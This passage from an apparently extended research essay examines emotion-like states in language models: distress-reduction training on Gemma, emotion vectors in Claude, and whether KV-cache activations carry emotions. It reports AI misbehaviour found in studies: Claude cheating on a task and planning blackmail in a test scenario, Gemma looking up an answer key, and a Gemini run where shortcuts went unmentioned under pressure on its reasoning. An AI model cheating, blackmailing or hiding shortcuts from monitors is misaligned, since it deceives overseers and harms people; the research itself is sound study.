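This training used only 280 pairs and reduced the share of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the effect carried over to factual questions, ordinary requests, and open-ended conversations in which another model tried to provoke negative emotions. Gemma did no worse on tests of maths, science, reasoning and emotional understanding.

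The calm replies still expressed emotion. In one that scored 0 for distress, Gemma tells the user, "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The training therefore taught Gemma not to break down, rather than to avoid all emotional language. A model trained to remove every expression of feeling might change differently.

Training also didn't remove Gemma's ability to continue a breakdown. Soligo and colleagues took extremely distressed replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them, and had different models continue them. Of the trained model's continuations, 38% still scored 5 or more, a lower rate than the original Gemma's and similar to the base model's. The trained model seldom starts to sound distressed, but it often continues in that tone once distressed text is in its context window. This resembles imitation driven by the words, although the study measured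 only how the models sounded, not what they chose.

### What changed inside Gemma

The loss rewards only calmer text, so the training could have taught Gemma to hide a state that remained active. Soligo and colleagues describe two checks for this in an appendix.

They first repeated the training while allowing only some of Gemma's 62 layers to change. The last layers are closest to the choice of the next word. Training the last 20 layers had too little effect, while training the last 30 worked almost as well as training all of them. Changing only layers 25 to 30, or only layers 30 to 35, brought the average distress score below 1.1 on every test, while changing layers 40 to 50 made little difference. This suggests that the training did not work by swapping emotional words for neutral ones at the end, because changing the late layers should then have been enough.

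The second method measured emotion at each layer. Soligo and colleagues assigned about 1,200 tokens to six basic emotions: anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. They then converted the activations at a given layer into a score ℓ for every token, as if that layer were the last one before the model chose a word. The level of an emotion E is

score(E) = average over tokens t in E of (ℓ_t − μ_t)/sd_t,

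where μ_t and sd_t are the token's average score and standard deviation in ordinary conversations. A score of 1 means that words for the emotion are, on average, one standard deviation more strongly favoured than usual. For measurements over whole conversations, the researchers also corrected for a tendency of all words' scores to rise and fall together.

Across 12 highly distressed conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original Gemma's middle layers, compared with about 0.5 in the trained model. In the original model, these emotions were already elevated 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional wording. The researchers also tracked one 12,000-token conversation in full. Anger in the original model averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn and later gave way to sadness, while neither emotion rose above 0.2 in the trained model.

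The internal signal was lower in the trained model even though both models processed the same distressed replies, which the original Gemma had written. If the researchers had measured each model on its own replies, the trained model would probably have scored lower just because it was processing calmer text.

Soligo and colleagues conclude that the training reduced Gemma's internal negative emotions as well as their expression. That is the better reading of the evidence so far, but the measure detects emotion by how strongly the activations favour emotional words, which the training was meant to make less likely. It would miss a state that influenced choices without favouring words like "angry". The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect reliably when the only standard for comparison is the emotion in the text.

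The evidence from the layers leaves a similar gap, because a model may settle on the tone of its reply well before its last layers. A change in the middle layers could therefore be a change in planned tone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activations about two thirds of the way through Claude represent the emotion that shapes the coming words. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, that would be around layer 41, close to the point after which training stopped being effective. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

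Measuring behaviour would help fill these gaps. Soligo and colleagues tested Gemma's abilities but not its gambling, refusals or willingness to cheat, and they note that rejection mostly led to self-criticism and changed little in what the models did. Jhaveri and colleagues found that the untrained Gemma looked up an answer key much more often after rejection. If the calmer Gemma no longer did so, that would be evidence that its state had changed. If it still did, either the state survived in a form the word scores don't detect, or the extra cheating never depended on frustration.

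### Claude before and after its assistant training

Most chat models learn a restrained tone during post-training, the stage that turns a model of human text into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before and after this stage, at the colon just before its reply. They used the same emotion vectors for both versions, assuming the vectors' meaning had not changed.

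Post-training increased the activity of vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and decreased the activity of those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". This is a shift towards less intense emotions, which psychologists call low arousal, and less pleasant ones. The shift was similar for neutral and difficult questions (a correlation of 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Post-training therefore seems to have changed Claude's general manner more than its response to particular provocations.

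The wording changed in the same direction. The researchers asked both versions how they felt about the possibility of Anthropic discontinuing them. The earlier version answered evenly that it had no strong sense of self-preservation or fear of being shut down. The later one said that, if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". When lavishly praised, the later version said it felt a bit uncomfortable. In both cases, the vectors for cheerful emotions were less active in the later version than in the earlier one, and those for uneasy or gloomy emotions were more active.

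In these examples, the final model expressed, if anything, more unease than the earlier one, and its activations matched, so post-training did not produce neutral wording over a more emotional internal state. But the comparison does not test masking directly, because post-training has many aims besides tone. The vector activations just before a reply also partly predict its wording, so they would shift with a more subdued reply whatever else is happening in the model. The differences were larger in later layers, which fits this explanation. Comparing the activation of the *deflection* vectors before and after post-training would be more informative, since an increase would suggest that Claude had learned to hold emotions back.

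Both Gemma and Claude thus changed inside when training changed their tone. This is some reassurance about the warning that such training might teach concealment, but a result from a different area makes the warning plausible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this pressure, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

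The two kinds of training may have turned out differently because of what else they rewarded. A model can still score better by taking a shortcut it no longer mentions, so training can reward the shortcut while discouraging any mention of it. Gemma, by contrast, gained nothing from distress over an impossible puzzle. If a desperation-like state helped a model pass its tests, as it helped Claude cheat on the list-summing task, training against desperate wording could turn out more like the Gemini run than the Gemma one.

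## Is there a lasting state, or is the emotion worked out again from the text?

When a researcher tells a model to use flat wording after three failed programs, the failure messages usually stay in the context window. If the model then turns down the coin toss, a state that has lasted since the failures could be the cause. But the model could also have worked out the emotion again from the messages when it had to choose. Its choices and wording would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes experiments that change a model's stored activations without changing the text, or the reverse.

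### How a model consults earlier text

Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a key and a value. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the key as an index that advertises what kind of information is present, and the value as the information itself. The model keeps both in a memory called the KV cache. At a later token, the head computes a query, which works like a question about the preceding text, and combines the earlier values according to how well their keys match it:

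output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d).

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in each key. If a token in a failure message has a match score q·kⱼ/√d that is 2 higher than another token's, it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight.

This happens in every layer for every token the model writes. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 such connections (8 heads per layer × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). Each connection carries 128 numbers.

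The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the model's fixed weights link one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes on far more than the transcript could. But Birch could respond that a model can rebuild its KV cache from the transcript at any time. Unless someone has steered the model, the rebuilt cache will be essentially the same as the original, so the cache holds nothing that the text and the weights don't already determine.

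### Emotion vectors follow the next words

In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the activation of the "desperate" vector through a whole transcript. Activation was low while the model read routine emails and rose sharply when it read Kyle begging a colleague to keep his affair private. It was high again while Alex planned the blackmail, then dropped when Alex answered a friendly email from the chief executive. The same vector represented Kyle's desperation and then Alex's, and its activation did not persist after the text moved on to something else.

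Earlier emotional text can affect later neutral words. In another test, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers barely differed between the two versions on the shared description. Late layers differed throughout it, though only slightly by the end. The difference became pronounced at the colon before the reply, where the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version.

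The model also seems to retrieve emotions when they become relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a text mentioned one person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the late layers, while the vector for the other's emotion stayed low.

For dialogues, they found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets are nearly at right angles, and neither is specific to the user or the assistant. This makes it harder to follow an assistant's fear through a conversation, because while the user is speaking, the assistant is the "other speaker" and its fear would appear along a different direction. A researcher who tracked only the ordinary "afraid" vector might think the fear had gone.

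### The search for a state at every token

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that stays on throughout a speaker's turns, whether or not the emotion is relevant at that moment. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of a character's emotion, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns. There were 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

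| Type of dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Emotion unexpressed, character discusses other people | 82.6% |

These figures, which come from dialogues the researchers held back from training, look like evidence of a lasting state, but the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its signal was very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content.

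The neutral-topic dialogues are the most relevant to flat wording, since they resemble an upset assistant doing an ordinary task. The classifier did worst on these, though still nearly six times better than chance. Even this result may not reflect a lasting state, because the model could have been retrieving the emotion from the opening description. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* has the same problem. It detected a user's emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply, but the user's message was still in the context window.

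Sofroniew and colleagues leave open the possibility that Claude has a lasting emotional state. They suggest that such a state could be nonlinear, which their classifier would miss, or could be stored in the keys and values until attention retrieves it. If those keys and values belong to only a few earlier tokens, a search for a signal present at every token would miss them. The researchers also made their emotion vectors from stories written for the purpose, and they can't rule out having missed representations specific to the Assistant character.

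### Does an emotion have to stay active?

People who receive terrible news stay sad even while they read something cheerful. If Goldenberg and Gross are right that an emotion must persist in this way, a "desperate" vector that switches on and off with the text is not an emotion, no matter how much it affects the model's choices while it is on.

Sofroniew and colleagues reply that this intuition may not apply to transformers. A brain has to maintain a state through continuous activity and chemical signals, because it can't look up exactly what it was doing ten minutes ago. A transformer can recall information from any earlier token when needed. An assistant that seems consistently afraid might therefore be activating the same emotion concept again at each step. They leave open whether this difference from a persistent state matters.

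Imagine a shopkeeper who receives a letter threatening to burn down her shop. Because of a memory disorder, her fear disappears within a minute of putting the letter down, so she rereads it before every business decision. Each time, her heart races and she turns down a risky deal, and then she is calm until the next decision.

It would be odd to deny that fear influenced those decisions just because it stopped in between. This supports the reply by Sofroniew and colleagues, at least on whether a state can shift a choice even when the wording is unemotional, because that depends on whether the state is present when the model chooses.

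But her fear would not carry over as ordinary fear does. Another shopkeeper, who read the same letter in the morning, might snap at a customer that afternoon without thinking about the letter, and might stay jumpy for an hour after the police said it was a hoax. Goldenberg and Gross are right that emotions carry over in this way, and an experiment can look for the same effect in a model. In the invented trial, the researcher could announce after the three failures that the test server was broken and that the replacement has been cancelled. If the model works out the emotion from the whole text each time, its choices should return to normal almost at once. If they stay cautious, something may have carried over, although the model might also have treated the announcement as false.

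The shopkeeper could also reread the letter calmly and turn down the deal because she may soon have to pay for repairs. To tell this apart from fear, someone would have to check her pulse as she decides. The equivalent for a model is to measure the emotion vector when it chooses and then subtract it.

The comparison is also inexact because a model uses keys and values it computed when it first processed the failure messages, rather than processing them again. It is as if the shopkeeper looked only at notes she had made in the margin when she first read the letter. Those notes could record her reaction as well as the letter's contents. They would last even though nothing in her stayed active, so they are a third possibility between a continuous state and working everything out again.

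### Deleting the induction

The most obvious test is to delete the failures and the news of the replacement, keep only the model's flat reply, and then offer the coin toss. There are two ways to do this, and they test different things.

One test is to give the model the remaining text as a new conversation. If the model wrote the same flat reply, such as "Ready for the next task", after the induction and in the calm version, it would now receive identical input, so its choices could differ only by chance. If the replies differ and the shift survives, the wording must have leaked something about the induction. This is a good test of leakage, but it can't detect a lasting state, because starting again from the text erases any state there was.

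The second deletion removes the keys and values of the induction but keeps those of the reply. The model computed the reply's keys and values while it could still attend to the failures, so they may hold information that the words "Ready for the next task" do not. If the shift survived this deletion but not the first, the stored activations of neutral words would be carrying the effect. If it disappeared in both, the model would need access to the induction itself. The researcher would have to make the same deletion in the calm version, since a gap in the cache might affect choices by itself.

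No published study seems to have run either version with a flat reply. The nearest result comes from Berg and Kaiser, who had models write about the two zones while steering them on one, then gave them the same text again without steering. The text alone still shifted the models' choice, and text written under stronger steering shifted it more. But the wording was far from flat. One passage written under negative steering describes a silence so heavy that it seems to crush the writer's chest.

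Other kinds of model could behave differently. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate, fixed-size list of numbers that they update after each interaction and keep after the original text has left the context window. In such a model, an emotional event could affect a choice long after its text had gone. The first kind of deletion would reveal this as long as the researcher did not reset the list.

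### Changing the activations under the same text

A researcher can also do the reverse, keeping the stored activations while replacing the text. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) did this with facts, giving models one prompt but the keys and values from another prompt with different information. When both keys and values were swapped, every model answered every prompt as if it had received the other one. When only the values were swapped, this happened for 50% (OLMo-2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of prompts.

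We can learn little about emotion from a complete swap of this kind. Earlier text affects later tokens only through its keys and values, so replacing them all is much the same as replacing the text. Swapping in the activations from the three failures would presumably restore the caution, but it would also restore the information that the programs had failed. A more useful experiment keeps the words the same and changes only the emotional part of the stored activations.

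Berg and Kaiser came close to this in the fixed-text version of their two-zone experiment. Here the models wrote all the passages without steering, and the researchers steered them only while they processed the finished text again. The researchers measured the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as

m = log P(S) − log P(U),

and subtracted the value of m for the same text processed entirely without steering. Any difference therefore had to come from the cache.

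The preference grew with the strength of the steering in OLMo-2-32B, the main model, and steering along random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked the model which zone it would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the model was not just repeating the name of the steered zone. The effect remained when the assistant's replies were empty and the conversation contained only the zones' names. Most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone accurately, which suggests that the steering changed their preference for the zone more than their recall of it.

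This is the best evidence that a model's cache can carry something like pleasantness that does not appear in the words. It is weaker evidence of a mood, because the effect was not specific to the model itself. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering them moved the model's own choice as much as steering its own visits did (the ratios were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models). It also changed the model's prediction of which zone Sam, who had visited neither, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly gives the zone a value that anyone choosing can use.

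Like the preference test with Claude, this design could hardly have detected a mood, because a mood would affect both options alike. A test for mood would need to steer the model on a neutral passage and then give it an unrelated choice, such as the coin toss.

The hidden effect was small in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, the method that also made Gemma calmer. The effect might depend on more than learning to predict text, or the base model may have been bad at making this kind of choice, since openly emotional passages also had only a small effect on it.

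### Steering and then stopping

If an emotion depends on continuous activity, its effects should end soon after the steering does. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this for several kinds of behaviour in four models, including the sentiment and politeness of their replies. They steered from the last token of the prompt and stopped after one token or five. This brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It could even determine how a model formatted its final answer to a maths problem, long after the steering had stopped and the model had worked through its reasoning.

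The effect of briefly steering a model can last in two ways. In one example, steering a single token towards refusal made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it then continued to refuse. It may have continued because it had already written "Sorry", much as word-driven imitation would predict. Or the steered token's key and value may have kept influencing the model. Zhu and Zhu raise both possibilities and say that their experiments can't distinguish them.

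They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, changing the activations of one existing token can alter an attention head's output in exactly the same way as adding a word to the prompt. This makes the distinction less sharp, because a trace of fear in the activations and the word "afraid" could have the same effect on that head.

Researchers have to hold the text fixed to rule out the possibility that the model's own words carry the emotion forward. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards one of nine concepts, among them love, fear and death, while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then stopped steering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept into its earlier activations. With no further explanation, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first gave the model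 a document explaining how it could access its earlier activations, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The trace was therefore still in the cache when the model denied it. The signal was much stronger in the middle and late layers but faded in the last two or three. Steering also changed the answers to some misleading factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be greater uncertainty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured whether the model could report the concept, not whether fear made it more cautious.

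Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Sauers and colleagues, who found emotion-related traces hundreds of tokens after a short period of steering. Together, these results make it plausible that emotional information can outlast the activity that produced it. To test whether it can also affect behavior when the wording is flat, a researcher could steer with the "desperate" vector during a neutral message and then stop steering. The researcher would insert the same neutral reply in every run before offering the coin toss. If the model still became more cautious, stored activations would be enough to shift an unrelated choice. If it did not, the effect would probably depend on continued steering or on emotional words.

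The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) would make this cleaner. It changes only the stored keys and values of an earlier token, once, after the model has processed the prompt. Later tokens then attend to the altered keys and values without further intervention on the model's activations.

### Putting an emotion back

An alternative is to save an emotion and restore it later. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried this with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with only one billion parameters. Glover found 310 features in a late layer that responded to emotional text but not neutral text. While the model read about an experience, a program recorded its activations, picked the 50 features that most distinguished the experience from others, and combined them into a vector that Glover calls an echo. When a new situation resembled the old one, the program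 added the echo to the activations at every token. The echo's strength, α, was set relative to the usual size of the activations, as in the Claude experiments.

At a strength of 0.05, the echo changed the model's descriptions. Glover gave the model three bad experiences in a warehouse district and three good ones in a sunny marketplace, then had it continue stories set in other places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not told which stories involved an echo, rated how threatening each one was from 1 to 10. The echo raised the average rating from 3.45 to 4.88 for a quiet, dark residential street and lowered it from 2.45 to 1.80 for a return to the marketplace.

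The same strength had no effect on choices. Glover asked the model to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, and a red one, where they had arrived safely. But as the strength increased to 0.20, the share of good choices rose from 15% to 67%. Glover then compared four conditions at that strength, with 40 valid answers in each. A "label" is a written summary of what had happened on the paths.

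| Good choices | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No echo | 20% | 52% |
| Echo | 22% | 80% |

The echo made little difference by itself but added about 28 percentage points to the effect of the label. Glover concludes that emotion amplifies knowledge without replacing it. With 40 answers per condition, the 95% interval for the echo alone is about −15 to 20 points, so the echo could still have a moderate effect by itself. The interval for what it adds to the label's effect is about 8 to 47 points.

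The task was also unusual because the model strongly preferred the colour blue, choosing it 65% to 100% of the time depending on the phrasing, and tended to pick whichever path came first. When the blue path came first, good choices rose from 10% with the label alone to 70% with the label and the vector together. Judging from the overall figures, the corresponding rates when the red path came first were about 95% and 90%. The whole gain therefore came from trials where the model had to overcome both habits. About half of the responses at a strength of 0.20 also drifted into unrelated stories. None of the four conditions combined the label with a random vector of the same size, so any strong disturbance might have weakened these habits enough for the label to take effect. A larger model with weaker habits might respond at a lower strength.

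In this model, a weak emotional signal changed the wording but not the choices, which is the reverse of what the masking view describes. The study also provides little evidence about whether models keep emotions on their own, since the program supplied the echo throughout each reply. When Glover reduced it gradually over the first 5 to 20 tokens, the results got worse. Zhu and Zhu found that one token was often enough, but they were changing tone, refusals and formatting in larger models, whereas Glover was trying to overcome a fixed preference in a small one.

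If emotion mainly amplifies what a model knows, the deletion test is harder to interpret. Removing the three failures from the context window would also remove the knowledge that makes a fear-like state relevant to the coin toss. The model might then gamble as usual even if a trace of the state survived. A researcher could check for this by deleting the emotional details but leaving a neutral summary of the failures in both the emotional and calm runs.
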